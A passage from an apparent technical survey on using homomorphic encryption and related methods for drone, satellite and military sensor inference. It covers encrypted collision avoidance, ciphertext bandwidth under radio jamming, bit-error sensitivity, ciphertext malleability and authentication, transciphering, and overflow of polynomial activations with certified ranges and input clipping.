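(x + a)(y + b) = xy + bx + ay + ab

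the second drone can subtract the last three terms under encryption to get xy. At the end it learns which of its own segments cross the other route, and it changes altitude there.

On small virtual machines, checking one pair of route segments took 4.4 seconds and used 4,634 bytes of traffic. A protocol based on garbled circuits took 6.1 seconds and used more than eight times as much traffic. On two Raspberry Pis, the encrypted check took 16.5 seconds. In that time, two drones flying towards each other, each at 15 metres per second, would close almost 500 metres. Checking all 100 pairs for two routes of ten segments each would take over seven minutes even on the faster machines, so the method suits planning before take-off better than avoiding a collision in flight. It also ignores time, so it would send a drone to another altitude even if the other had crossed the same spot much earlier.

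Satellite operators have more time to plan. *Encrypted Collision Avoidance Maneuver via Variational Optimization* (Jang, Suh and colleagues, 2026) treats the satellites' estimated positions as public but hides how uncertain each operator is about them. An operator's tracking accuracy can be sensitive, and it affects how far a satellite needs to move. The two operators hold separate shares of the secret key, so neither can decrypt anything alone.

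An ordinary program would search for the manoeuvre that uses the least fuel while keeping the collision risk below a limit. Jang and colleagues avoid the comparisons this involves by using a weighted average, much as mmFHE does for distance. The server generates 1,024 random manoeuvres around a rough plan based on public data. It gives more weight to those that use little fuel, and uses the encrypted uncertainties to give less weight to those that leave the collision risk too high. A degree-13 polynomial approximates the risk weighting. The server returns two encrypted sums, which the operators decrypt together and divide to get the average manoeuvre.

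If some good manoeuvres pass on one side of the other satellite and some on the opposite side, averaging them might produce a path straight towards it. Sampling around a rough plan should make this less likely. Jang and colleagues tried the method on six real warnings of close approaches, with predicted miss distances of 77 to 243 metres. It brought the estimated chance of collision below 1 in 10,000 every time, but the manoeuvres required 24–63% more fuel than those from a conventional unencrypted method.

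Jang and colleagues did not have the operators' real uncertainty data, so they made substitutes by altering the public estimates. They chose encryption settings for demonstration only and gave no running times. They say the encrypted method saves fuel compared with planning from public data, which is the main reason to use it, but they report no figures for that comparison.

### Drones that carry keys and ciphertexts

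In *A Privacy-Preserving UAV-Assisted Secure Wireless Communication and Computing System*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2026) use two drones to help two parties perform a joint calculation without showing each other their inputs. One drone generates and delivers the keys. The other collects both parties' ciphertexts and computes on them as it flies back. The experiment used company credit records, not sensor readings.

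The system calculates weighted sums and matrix products and evaluates decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, but it does not run a neural network. A weighted sum took about 0.8 seconds and a decision tree about 5.5 seconds, with the tree's accuracy between 97.4% and 98.4%. Zhou and colleagues describe this accuracy as evidence of robustness, by which they mean that it stayed steady as the amount of data grew, not that the system withstood interference. They sent data over Bluetooth across 5 metres and used a security setting of 80 bits, well below the usual 128.

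This design would be risky near an enemy, who might capture the first drone while it still held the secret key. The protocol relies on the owners recovering both drones and wiping them.

### Defence trials and test conditions

Armed forces have shown interest in encrypted inference but have published very little about how well it works. Enveil, which won the US Army contract in 2024, says its products use homomorphic encryption and MPC, but the contract doesn't establish how well they work. Duality advertises its sonar demonstration for allied navies as using *confidential computing*, the industry's term for computing inside TEEs, so the demonstration may provide little evidence about FHE.

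Some of the research also has looser ties to defence. The Griffiss Institute, a non-profit that works with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, funded Luedeman and colleagues, and one of the satellite researchers works for the defence company Anduril. Few published systems appear to run encrypted networks on military radar targets, satellite images or intercepted radio signals. No defence body seems to have released measurements from a field trial, though classified trials may exist.

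None of the six research groups reported testing its system under jamming or spoofing. Nguyen and colleagues list jamming as a threat to a drone's radio link but did not simulate it. No group added noise to its data to see when the system would start to give wrong answers.

| System | Neural network? | Test data | Noise | Several targets | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, Ahmed and colleagues | Yes for gestures, no for vital signs | Stored indoor recordings | Ordinary sensor noise only | No, one person at a time | No | No |
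| Face identification, Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Photographs of 11 people | None added | No, one face at a time | No | No |
| Drone navigation, Aggarwal and colleagues | Yes | Simulated camera images | None added | Not reported | No | No |
| Drone collisions, Luedeman and colleagues | No | 30 random line segments | None added | No, one pair of segments at a time | No | No |
| Satellite collisions, Jang and colleagues | No | Six real warnings with substitute private data | Modelled position uncertainty only | No, one pair of satellites at a time | No | No |
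| Drone couriers, Zhou and colleagues | No | Company credit records | None added | Not applicable | No | No |

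## What happens when the link carrying encrypted data is jammed?

Jamming the link between a drone and its server mostly affects whether and when an answer arrives. Answers that arrive should be as accurate as usual, provided the receiver discards damaged data. Encryption makes jamming a bigger problem because it makes the messages much larger. None of the groups that built the systems above measured this effect, but Ahmed and colleagues published the message sizes for mmFHE, their encrypted radar system, which are enough to work out much of it with simple arithmetic.

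### From 0.1 megabytes to 22

Ten seconds of mmFHE's breathing and heartbeat data consist of 200 frames of 64 complex numbers. At 8 bytes per number, that is about 0.1 MB. The encrypted version takes up 22 MB, roughly 215 times as much.

A CKKS ciphertext takes up about 2N·log₂Q bits, however little data it holds. With polynomials of length N = 32,768 and a modulus Q large enough for 11 levels, each of mmFHE's ciphertexts is 5.5 MB, or about 670 bits per coefficient. The client sends four of them for ten seconds of data, 22 MB in total. One pair holds the real and imaginary parts of the data, and the other is for a later stage of the processing. Before Ahmed and colleagues repacked the data, the same ten seconds took 4.3 GB.

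To keep up with the radar, the client has to upload 17.6 megabits per second (Mbit/s), compared with 0.08 Mbit/s for unencrypted data. The gesture version sends 156 MB every three seconds, which requires 416 Mbit/s. The table shows how long one upload would take at the approximate top speeds of several kinds of link, though real links are usually slower.

| Link | Upload speed | Vital signs, unencrypted | Vital signs, encrypted | Gesture, encrypted |
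|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16, a NATO tactical data link | 0.115 Mbit/s | 7 s | 25 min | 3 h |
| Iridium Certus satellite terminal | 0.35 Mbit/s | 2 s | 8 min | 1 h |
| Drone link in Zhou and colleagues | 1 Mbit/s | 0.8 s | 176 s | 21 min |
| Satellite broadband | 20 Mbit/s | 0.04 s | 9 s | 62 s |
| Fast military mesh radio | 100 Mbit/s | 0.01 s | 2 s | 12 s |

Link 16 could barely carry the unencrypted vital signs in real time. The encrypted version needs satellite broadband or better, and none of these links can carry encrypted gestures in real time.

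Zhou and colleagues use drones to carry keys and ciphertexts between two parties, and report a transfer time of 3.2 seconds on their 1 Mbit/s link. The link can carry 0.4 MB in that time. Their encryption settings imply ciphertexts of about 6.5 MB, which would take 52 seconds to send, so these figures are hard to reconcile.

The encrypted answers are large too. For each window of data, mmFHE's server returns 33 MB for vital signs or 6 MB for five gesture scores. These figures seem to assume full-size ciphertexts, but the calculation uses up most of the modulus, and a ciphertext with a single 60-bit factor left would take up only about 0.5 MB. *Downlink (T)FHE ciphertexts compression* (Bondarchuk, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) shrinks TFHE results to less than ten times the size of the plaintext, partly by dropping the least significant bits. If a command post connected to the server by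 cable decrypts the answers, they don't cross the jammed link, but a drone that has to act on the answer still needs a message back.

The server also needs the client's auxiliary keys, which total 1.4 GB for vital signs and 2.7 GB for gestures. At 1 Mbit/s, sending them would take about three hours and six hours respectively, so a unit should load them over a cable before the mission. Changing the secret key means sending a new set.

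### A weaker jammer is enough

A jammer adds noise at the receiver, which lowers the rate at which data can get through. The theoretical limit is

C = B·log₂(1 + S/(N + J))

where B is the bandwidth, S is the power of the wanted signal, N is the ordinary noise (not the polynomial length) and J is the jamming. Take a 5 MHz channel on which the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. Without jamming, it can carry up to 33 Mbit/s. The encrypted vital signs no longer fit once the jamming is about 9 times as strong as the noise, while the unencrypted data fit until it is nearly 9,000 times as strong.

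The jammer therefore needs only about a thousandth of the power to stop the encrypted stream. At the same power, it could stop the stream from about 30 times as far away in open air, where power falls with the square of distance. These numbers are only a guide, because real radios fall short of the theoretical limit. But military radios resist jamming largely by spreading a small amount of data over a wide band or hopping between frequencies, and a stream that already fills the channel leaves little room for either.

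### Lost packets

Networks split data into packets, often of about 1,500 bytes, so one 5.5 MB ciphertext fills about 3,700 packets. If the link loses 1% of packets at random, the chance that they all arrive at the first attempt is 0.99³⁷⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶. The unencrypted radar data fill only 69 packets, and the chance that all of those arrive at the first attempt is about one in two.

Unencrypted data also remain useful when incomplete. Losing a packet removes about three of the 200 radar frames, and software can estimate the missing frames from those on either side. A ciphertext with a missing packet is useless, because decryption and decoding combine all the coefficients to produce each reading.

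The usual remedy is *retransmission*, in which the receiver requests any missing packets. This works well at 1% loss. About 37 packets go missing the first time and usually one or none the second time, and total traffic rises by only 1%. If the jammer destroys half the packets, traffic doubles and the last packet typically arrives after about 13 rounds of requests, which add about eight seconds over a geostationary satellite. The requests also need a working return link, which the enemy may be jamming as well.

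Traditional versions of TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data, can worsen the effects of jamming because they treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. By a standard approximation, 1% loss on a geostationary link limits TCP to about 0.24 Mbit/s, however fast the link is. The 22 MB upload would then take about 12 minutes, so a drone needs a protocol designed for links that lose packets.

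*Forward error correction* avoids the requests by sending spare packets in advance. In the simplest case, the sender adds a third packet that combines packets A and B, and the receiver can rebuild both from any two of the three. For a whole ciphertext, about 2% extra packets would cover a 1% loss, and nearly 50% extra would cover a 30% loss. Large messages need a slightly smaller share of spare packets because random losses average out. A jammer that blocks the link for two seconds destroys every packet sent in that time, so the sender has to spread the packets over a longer period, which adds delay.

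### One wrong bit

Interference can also damage a packet without destroying it. If one bit of an unencrypted 8-bit pixel flips, the pixel's brightness changes by at most 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a network will usually give the same answer.

The effect of an error in a ciphertext depends on how the software stores it. In the earlier worked example, a reading of 0.5 became the ciphertext (7,345,130, 4,218,307), which decrypts to 51, or 0.51 after scaling. Changing the last digit of the first number from 0 to 1 gives 0.52, which hardly matters, but changing its first digit from 7 to 8 gives about 10,000.

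In practical CKKS software, an error in any digit can do harm, because of two techniques that make the software faster. The *residue number system* replaces each long coefficient with its remainders after division by several smaller primes. With the primes 97 and 101, for example, the number 51 becomes the pair (51, 51). If an error changes the pair to (52, 51), it represents 7,424, the only number below 9,797 with those remainders. The *number theoretic transform*, a relative of the Fourier transform, speeds up polynomial multiplication but spreads an error in one value across all the coefficients.

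In *Understanding the Error Sensitivity of Privacy-Aware Computing*, Mazzanti, Mocskos and colleagues (2025) flipped one bit while encoding a picture of a handwritten digit. The recovered picture was close to the original without the two techniques but unrecognisable with them. In *On the Sensitivity to Errors in Homomorphic Computing*, Mazzanti, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that any single flipped bit ruined the result when the software used the number theoretic transform.

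Rajagede and Solihin (2025), in *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults*, tested how flipped bits affect a neural network. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of a small encrypted image classifier to about 10%, no better than guessing among its ten classes. The unencrypted version still scored about 90% with one flipped bit and nearly 80% with three. In tests of individual operations such as addition and rotation, every flipped bit produced a wrong result under both CKKS and the exact scheme BGV.

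Mu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption*, found a lower rate, with about 22% of flipped bits silently corrupting the answer. They flipped bits in the running program, where many flips have no effect or cause a crash. Errors on a radio link are more like the ones Rajagede and Solihin introduced by damaging the stored data directly, though neither group used a radio.

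Mu and colleagues also found that corruption usually affected every slot, with errors as large as 10¹²⁵. The server can't detect these errors, but a client that decrypts a score of 10¹²⁵ can easily reject it. Software that only picks the largest score would still report a label such as "truck" or "tank".

TFHE should behave differently from CKKS, although Rajagede and Solihin did not test it. Each basic ciphertext holds one small value, so an error initially damages only that value, and rounding removes errors in the lowest bits. An error in the highest bits can turn one valid value into another, such as 3 into 11. This does less damage than an error in CKKS but is harder to notice.

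Error-detecting codes can make accidental corruption very rare. Nam, Moitra and colleagues, in *Rhychee-FL*, modelled encrypted training over a 5G link and estimated the chance that a damaged packet passes unnoticed as

(bits per packet) × (bit error rate) × (chance that the check misses an error)

If one bit in a million is wrong, a 16-bit checksum would let a damaged packet into mmFHE's vital-signs data about once in 370 uploads, or roughly once an hour, because it misses about one error in 65,536. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a stronger code that many links already use, would let one through about once in eight years.

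### Changing a ciphertext on purpose

An attacker can get past an error-detecting code by changing the data and then recalculating the code. Homomorphic ciphertexts are also *malleable*, meaning someone without the secret key can change their contents predictably. Adding 100 to the first number in the worked example changes the reading from 0.51 to 1.51. Similarly, an enemy able to replace packets on mmFHE's uplink could add a false echo at a chosen distance. With the public key, an attacker can replace the reading altogether.

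The drone should therefore put each packet inside a second, ordinary layer of *authenticated encryption*. It encrypts the packet and computes a short tag using a key it shares with the server. The server recomputes the tag and discards the packet if its result doesn't match the tag it received. With AES-GCM, a widely used method, this adds about 28 bytes, or less than 2% of a packet. Each packet also needs a sequence number, covered by the tag, so that the server can reject old packets that an enemy has recorded and resent.

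An outer layer of authentication tags lets the server detect and discard corrupted data, which retransmission and forward error correction can then recover. The tags should cover individual packets, since a single tag for a whole 5.5 MB ciphertext would force the server to discard all of it because of one wrong bit. The outer layer protects data only on the link, because the server removes it before computing.

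Some researchers have tried to build this protection into the homomorphic scheme. Fauser's thesis on cloud-based control systems develops a scheme meant to recover the true sensor data even after an attacker has altered the ciphertexts, but authenticated encryption is the more mature choice for a drone.

### One big upload or many small messages

With FHE, the link can fail while the server computes, once the upload is complete, and the answer can wait until the link recovers.

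A drone taking part in secure multi-party computation (MPC) has to stay connected throughout, and lost messages add to the delay. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, and the sender waits 1.2 seconds before resending, a hundred exchanges over a geostationary satellite take nearly 90 seconds instead of 60. If the connection fails completely partway through, the parties may have to start again with new random numbers.

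MPC looks much better when two servers on the ground do the computing and the drone only sends them shares of its data. Each share is about the same size as the original data, so the two shares for ten seconds of vital signs take about 0.2 MB, or 0.4 MB if the servers use 64-bit numbers. The servers can exchange their many messages over a cable that the enemy can't jam. Both shares have to arrive, but the drone sends 50 to 100 times less data than it would with FHE.

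A trusted execution environment (TEE) requires sending even less data, because it accepts data under ordinary encryption. The upload stays at about 0.1 MB, plus a short exchange to check the server. FHE requires less trust than these alternatives, but it has to send much more data, which is a severe disadvantage on a jammed link.

### Sending compact data and converting it later

*Transciphering* avoids most of the extra data that FHE adds to the upload. The drone encrypts its data with an ordinary cipher, and the server converts the result into FHE ciphertexts without seeing the contents.

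The drone and the owner share a short key, K. Before the flight, the owner sends the server a homomorphic encryption of K. For each reading m, the drone uses K and a counter to generate a number k that looks random, and sends

c = m + k

The server runs the same cipher on the encrypted K to get an encrypted k, then subtracts this from c to get an encrypted m. The upload is again about 0.1 MB in 69 packets, and an undetected bit error affects only one or a few readings.

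This saving requires more computation on the server. Common ciphers such as AES need many operations that are slow under FHE, so cryptographers have designed alternatives. *Transistor* (Baudrin, Belaïd and colleagues) presents one for TFHE. It converts a little over 60 bits per second on an ordinary processor, which is among the faster results for that scheme. At that speed, ten seconds of vital signs would take almost four hours to convert. Ciphers for CKKS can convert thousands of values at once and should be faster, but they use up levels that the neural network also needs.

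The server can do the slow part in advance, since k depends on the key and the counter, not the data. When the data arrive, the server only has to subtract. At mmFHE's current ciphertext sizes, an hour of vital signs would need about 8 GB of storage. For planned flights, this could make transciphering practical even with a slow cipher.

The drone now carries K as well as a public key, which weakens the protection against capture. A captor who extracts K can read any recorded traffic encrypted with it. Changing K often would limit the damage, but the server would need an encrypted copy of each new key.

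Transciphering also works in only one direction. Bondarchuk and colleagues explain that the server can't turn an FHE result back into AES because AES itself would have to support computation on encrypted data. They describe a simpler way to shrink uploads, in which the sender and receiver generate the random half of each ciphertext from a shared seed instead of sending it. This would cut mmFHE's upload to about 11 MB, but the drone would have to encrypt with the secret key, and losing that key would be even worse than losing K.

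### Is the upload worth it?

With a network as small as mmFHE's, the sensing device probably doesn't need to send its data over a link at all. On Ahmed and colleagues' workstation, the whole vital-signs calculation takes 2.8 milliseconds without encryption. A Raspberry Pi takes 0.84 seconds just to encrypt the same data. Even if the Pi ran the calculation 100 times more slowly than the workstation, it would finish in 0.28 seconds, a third of the time it takes to encrypt the data.

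The drone could then send the answer in a single packet. If the jammer destroyed half of all packets at random, sending ten copies would get the answer through 99.9% of the time. If the link failed completely, the drone would still have the answer and could act on it.

If a network is too large or too secret to carry, encrypting only the input to the final network, as RPRS does, would also shrink the upload. RPRS uses polynomials a quarter as long as mmFHE's, which limits each ciphertext to about 0.45 MB at the usual security level. If the input fits into one ciphertext, sending it at 1 Mbit/s would take less than four seconds.

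## What happens when noisy or corrupted readings enter an encrypted network?

Noise makes any network less accurate, encrypted or not. In a CKKS network, an unusually large reading can also push the inputs to the polynomial activations outside the range where the polynomials approximate the functions they replace, and the answer may then be meaningless.

### What noise costs without encryption

Engineers measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power. At 20 dB the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, and at −20 dB it has one hundredth.

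Song, Stratigopoulos and Aboushady (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Neural Network Accelerator for End-to-End Multitask RF Signal Recognition*, trained a small network to recognise 11 types of modulation, the different ways of encoding information in a radio wave. Its accuracy was 90% at 0 dB and more than 99% above 4 dB. Its average accuracy over levels from −20 to +30 dB was 73.3%, which implies that it was right about a third of the time below 0 dB, compared with 9% for guessing.

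A network with 56 times as many weights raised the average only to 75.5%, so a bigger network can't recover much of the information lost to noise. Design matters more near the threshold, where another small network needed about 2.5 times the signal power (4 dB more) to reach 90%.

Corrupted images also make classifiers less accurate. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. A standard ResNet-50 classified about 76% of the clean photographs correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones. Newer networks do better but still lose accuracy.

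An encrypted network inherits these losses because it computes nearly the same function as the unencrypted one. Encryption noise should add little. Ahmed and colleagues put the accumulated rounding error in their encrypted radar at about 10⁻¹¹ for vital signs and 10⁻¹⁴ for gestures, compared with sensor noise above 10⁻⁶ on the same scale. The largest error they measured at any step was 0.007, at a point where squaring had produced large values, which also make polynomial activations dangerous.

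### One reading that is too large

Suppose a designer expects the inputs to an activation to lie between −3 and 3. The least-squares quadratic for ReLU on that range is

ReLU(x) ≈ 0.281 + 0.5x + 0.156x²

At x = 3 the quadratic gives 3.19, close to ReLU's 3. If a jammer's noise has 100 times the signal's power, the readings grow to about ten times their usual size. At x = 30 the quadratic gives about 156 instead of 30. Passing that value through a second activation of the same kind gives about 3,880, and a third gives 2.3 million, whereas ReLU would have returned 30 each time. Large negative readings also produce errors, since −30 gives 126 instead of 0.

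This is an *overflow event*, in which an input pushes a value inside the network outside its approximation range. A small excess may do little harm. At x = 4, for example, the quadratic gives 4.78, and the network may still output the right label.

Higher-degree polynomials fit better inside the range, but their error grows faster outside it. A standard degree-118 approximation of ReLU on the same range gives about 10¹⁸ at x = 3.3, only 10% beyond the edge.

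Values this large can exceed the range the modulus allows, causing what cryptographers call *wrap-around*. CKKS keeps only remainders after division by the modulus, and treats those above half the modulus as negative numbers. In the earlier example, the last ciphertext had a modulus of 1,000 and a scale of 100, so it could hold only values between −5 and 5. A result of 7.2 would be stored as 720, which is above 500, so CKKS would treat it as 720 − 1,000 = −280 and the client would decrypt −2.8.

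Real ciphertexts have much more room for large values, but that room shrinks as the network runs because each rescaling removes a factor of the modulus, while the runaway values keep growing. Wrap-around also spreads to every slot because decoding combines all the coefficients, so one bad range bin can ruin the results for all the others in the same ciphertext.

As with bit errors, only the client can notice an overflow, and only if the decrypted scores are implausibly large. A mild overflow that produces ordinary-looking scores is harder to catch.

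### Ordinary inputs that overflow

Designers usually set approximation ranges from sample data. Kern and colleagues tested such ranges by setting them on one dataset and counting how many inputs from another caused an overflow.

They also searched for small changes to the inputs that would cause more overflows. Their algorithm adjusted the noise in each input, and for images also the rotation and sometimes the position, to push the network's internal values as far as it could from the centre of their ranges. The changes were small enough for the images to remain recognisable. For images of digits, the algorithm could rotate each image by up to 23 degrees, shift it by up to 20% and change each pixel by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

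| Network | Ranges set on | Overflow tested on | Overflow, unaltered inputs | Overflow, after search | Accuracy, sampled ranges | Accuracy, certified ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Half of HELOC | The other half | 0% | 0.05% | 71.86% | 71.86% |
| Handwritten digits | MNIST | USPS | 5.18% | 12.30% | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Photographs, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 0.10% | 69.54% | 69.50% |
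| Photographs, larger network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 46.70% | 77.28% | 75.13% |

The accuracy columns refer to the original datasets. Kern and colleagues calculated the certified ranges in the last column instead of sampling, and with these ranges no input caused an overflow in any test.

The 5.18% figure is the most relevant to ordinary sensor problems because nobody had altered the USPS images. They are the same size as the MNIST digits and the task is the same, but they come from a different source. A radar network could face a similar change if its designer set the ranges using recordings from one radar and the operator then connected another.

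The 46.70% figure is closer to a worst case because the algorithm was searching for overflows. Random noise of the same strength would probably cause far fewer, though an enemy could run a similar search. Both photograph networks had an overflow rate of 0% on unaltered pictures, so testing only with clean data would not have revealed that one of them was fragile.

Most of these figures come from running the polynomial networks without encryption. Kern and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of the digits under real CKKS encryption, and every overflow led to an arithmetic error. They did not report the same check for the photographs, so the claim that 46.70% of those answers would be unusable is an inference, though a reasonable one.

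### How to certify a range

A designer can calculate the most extreme values any allowed input could produce, instead of sampling. The neuron in the earlier example had weights of 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum can't exceed 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 or fall below −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, so a polynomial fitted to that range can never overflow at that neuron.

The next layer is harder because its inputs come from the polynomial, not from the original activation. Kern and colleagues handle this by calculating the polynomial's largest error within its range. If ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.9 and the error is at most 0.01, the polynomial's output lies between −0.01 and 0.91. They use those limits to bound the next layer and fit its polynomials, then repeat the process for each remaining layer. Existing verification software works well on ordinary activations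 but poorly on high-degree polynomials, so they have it treat each polynomial as the original activation plus an unknown error no larger than the calculated maximum.

The calculated ranges are safe but often too wide. If one neuron outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, their sum is always 1. But a method that uses only the range of each output, 0 to 1, would give the sum a range of 0 to 2. Good verification software tracks some of these relationships, but the remaining excess width accumulates from layer to layer.

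A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree for the same precision. On the larger photograph network, certified polynomials of degree 119 cut accuracy from 77.28% to 65.20%. Raising the degree to 247 raised accuracy to 75.13% but increased the time per image from 167 to 191 seconds on a laptop processor. The network needed 66 levels.

Kern and colleagues reduced the error by giving each neuron its own polynomial, since some neurons have much narrower ranges than others. CKKS can apply different coefficients in different slots with almost no extra computation. With high-degree polynomials, this approach made the error at least 4.7 times smaller on one test network and at least 18 times smaller on the other. They also trained the networks with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the ranges narrow.

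For most networks, GELU gave much tighter guarantees than ReLU. In the largest photograph network, however, the ReLU version kept all its accuracy at degree 247 (76.31%, compared with 76.30% for the original), while the GELU version lost about two percentage points.

### What the certificate guarantees

The method guarantees that no input from a declared set will cause an overflow. For photographs, the set contains every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, including pure static. This doesn't guarantee that the label will be right. If a certified network receives static, it returns scores of normal size, and the client still gets a label. An overflow might have produced absurd scores that the client could reject.

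The method also guarantees a limit on how far the polynomial network's scores can be from the original network's. For a four-layer digit network with GELU, the limit was 0.0003, while the scores ranged from about −19 to 25. The polynomials can therefore change the label only when the top two scores are almost tied. For the larger photograph network, the limit was 18.64 and the scores ranged from about −15 to 20, so the guarantee rules out almost no label changes. Neither limit includes the encryption noise, which Kern and colleagues measured on sample data but did not bound.

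The largest network Kern and colleagues certified has 10,300 neurons. It predicts the remaining life of aircraft components from 20 sensors, the closest of their examples to a military sensor task. Each encrypted prediction took 158 seconds. The image classifier ResNet-20 has almost 190,000 activations, and they expect their limits to become loose on deep image classifiers, which would also need bootstrapping. Certification therefore suits the small networks that might process a radar or radio signal, but it doesn't yet extend to typical image networks.

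Earlier certified methods covered less. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Manino, Magri and colleagues, introduced one of them, LiGAR, which works backwards from an acceptable error in the scores. It estimates how strongly an error at each neuron affects the scores, then allows larger errors where the effect is smallest, so that those neurons can use polynomials that need less computation.

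Manino and colleagues tested LiGAR on a digit-recognition network with six hidden layers. Its guarantee covered only small neighbourhoods around 1,000 sample images, so a badly corrupted image could fall outside them. The largest errors they observed were about 14 to 2,000 times smaller than the guaranteed limit. LiGAR sets the degree of each polynomial but not the coefficients. They did not run the network under encryption.

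*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2026) presents ZONOPOLY, a later method that does calculate the coefficients. It handles only fully connected networks with ReLU. On a digit network, the newer method's error limits were about 1.2 times tighter, so its main advance is that it works with more kinds of network.

### Scaling and clipping before encryption

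A certificate is useful only if every input belongs to the declared set, so the client must ensure this before encrypting. The simplest way is *clipping*, which replaces any reading above a limit with the limit. This takes one or two comparisons per reading, which only the client can make. Clipped inputs and certified ranges together prevent overflow, however strong the jamming is.

Scaling matters even in mmFHE, whose activations are exact squares with no approximation range to exceed, because its values can still outgrow the modulus. In the gesture version, the energy weighting and the network's two squarings together produce terms that grow with the 40th power of the signal's amplitude. Doubling the amplitude would multiply those terms by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

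The client can prevent this by scaling the data first. The network's weights also include a correction for the expected energy, but Ahmed and colleagues set it in advance, so it can't adapt if the signal suddenly becomes much stronger.

The best way to scale depends on the interference. Suppose normal readings lie between −1 and 1, a target's echo measures 0.5, ordinary noise 0.01, and a brief burst of jamming 50. If the client divides everything by the largest reading, nothing overflows, but the echo shrinks to 0.01, the usual size of noise, and the network may miss the target. If the client instead keeps a fixed scale and clips at 1, the burst becomes 1 and the echo stays at 0.5.

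A fixed scale works less well when the signal's normal strength varies, as it does when a target moves closer. In that case, the client could divide the readings by their median strength, which a short burst barely changes, and then clip the result.

Neither scaling nor clipping can recover the echo from continuous jamming. If almost every reading is near 50 or −50, clipping turns the signal into 1s and −1s with little trace of the target. Dividing by 50 keeps the shape of the waveform, but the echo is still 100 times weaker than the jamming. Both methods can keep the encrypted network from doing worse than an ordinary one, but they can't restore information that the sensor never captured clearly.

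The sensor's own hardware also clips strong signals. A radar's 12-bit converter, which turns voltage into numbers, can only output values from −2,048 to 2,047. A signal beyond that range *saturates* the converter, which flattens the peaks of the wave. The designer therefore has a firm limit on the readings, but a network certified for the converter's full range has to allow for values far larger than most real signals.

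Radio is particularly difficult because, as Song and colleagues note, raw radio samples vary over a much wider range than image pixels. In their unencrypted network, storing intermediate values with 8 bits reduced accuracy too much, so they used 16. A polynomial activation similarly has to be precise for weak signals without producing excessively large outputs for strong ones.

Saturation can also create false targets. Flattening a wave adds new frequencies, including one at three times the original. A chirp radar calculates distance from frequency, so a strong echo from 2 kilometres away could produce a weaker false one at 6 kilometres. Clipping after the Fourier transform has sorted the echoes by distance doesn't create such targets, but it can't remove existing ones.

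### Normalising inside the network

Even with well-scaled inputs, values can grow in later layers. AboulAtta, Ossadnik and Ahmadi (2019), in *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, proposed rescaling them before each activation with

x′ = (r_max − r_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min) + r_min

Here r_min and r_max are the ends of the approximation range, and x_min and x_max are the smallest and largest values in the current training batch. During training, this puts every value inside the range.

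During inference the server can't find the smallest and largest values of encrypted data, so the network rescales values using the average minimum and maximum from training. If those averages are −10 and 20, and the approximation range is −3 to 3, a value of 5 becomes 0, but a value of 200 becomes 39, far outside the range. The method takes no extra levels because the designer can build the fixed correction into the weights. It works well for data that resemble the training set but does not protect against unusual inputs.

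### Wider ranges and range-aware training

The most direct remedy is to make the ranges wider than the sample data require. Kern and colleagues note that some designers double them, but doubling the ranges still guarantees nothing. It also has a price. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, show how to stretch a polynomial r(x) that approximates ReLU between −1 and 1 so that it covers −B to B:

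ReLU(x) ≈ B × r(x/B)

Because the error grows in proportion to the range, a wider range needs a more precise polynomial. A single polynomial would need a very high degree, so Lee and colleagues feed the output of one small polynomial into another, typically two or three times. With this method, a range 16 times as wide needs about four extra levels per activation, for example 15 instead of 11. Over the 19 activations in ResNet-20, that adds about 76 levels, which would require much more bootstrapping.

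*A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (Chiang, 2024) describes two alternatives from earlier research. One uses special polynomials to shrink a large input into a small range before computing the activation. The number of operations grows only with the logarithm of the original range, so very wide ranges become practical. This method works best for functions that level off at both ends, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. ReLU keeps rising, so shrinking its input would lose the value it is supposed to pass on.

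The other alternative replaces the polynomial with a sum of sine and cosine waves. These waves repeat outside the chosen range instead of growing, so an unusual input should give a wrong value of normal size. But CKKS has to compute the waves with polynomials too, and these also have limited ranges, so the method still fails when inputs are extreme enough.

Training can also keep the values small, as in the method from Baruch and colleagues described earlier. *Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Neural Networks using Low-Degree Polynomial Approximations and Structural Optimizations* (2025) penalizes only values outside the chosen range. It also clips values early in training, when the weights are still close to random and many values fall outside that range. *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar penalty to train networks with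 activations of up to degree eight, which in several cases were about as accurate as ReLU networks.

Range-aware training requires access to the training data. The penalty also affects only the kinds of input that appear in training, and the server can't clip values during encrypted inference as the software did during training. A designer who expects jamming should therefore include jammed and saturated recordings both in the training data and in the samples used to set the ranges. This would take little extra work, but it wouldn't guarantee robustness to new kinds of interference.

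### Do other encrypted methods overflow?

TFHE, secure multi-party computation (MPC) and trusted execution environments (TEEs) can all compute ReLU exactly, which removes the main cause of runaway values. With exact ReLU, a reading ten times too large makes later values roughly ten times too large, whereas each quadratic activation squares that factor. But all three methods store values in a fixed number of bits, so large values can still overflow.

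TFHE is the most exposed to overflow because it works best with very small numbers. Four signed bits can represent whole numbers from −8 to 7, so 5 + 6 wraps around to −5, which ReLU turns into zero. The strongest evidence for a target could therefore disappear without producing a suspicious score.

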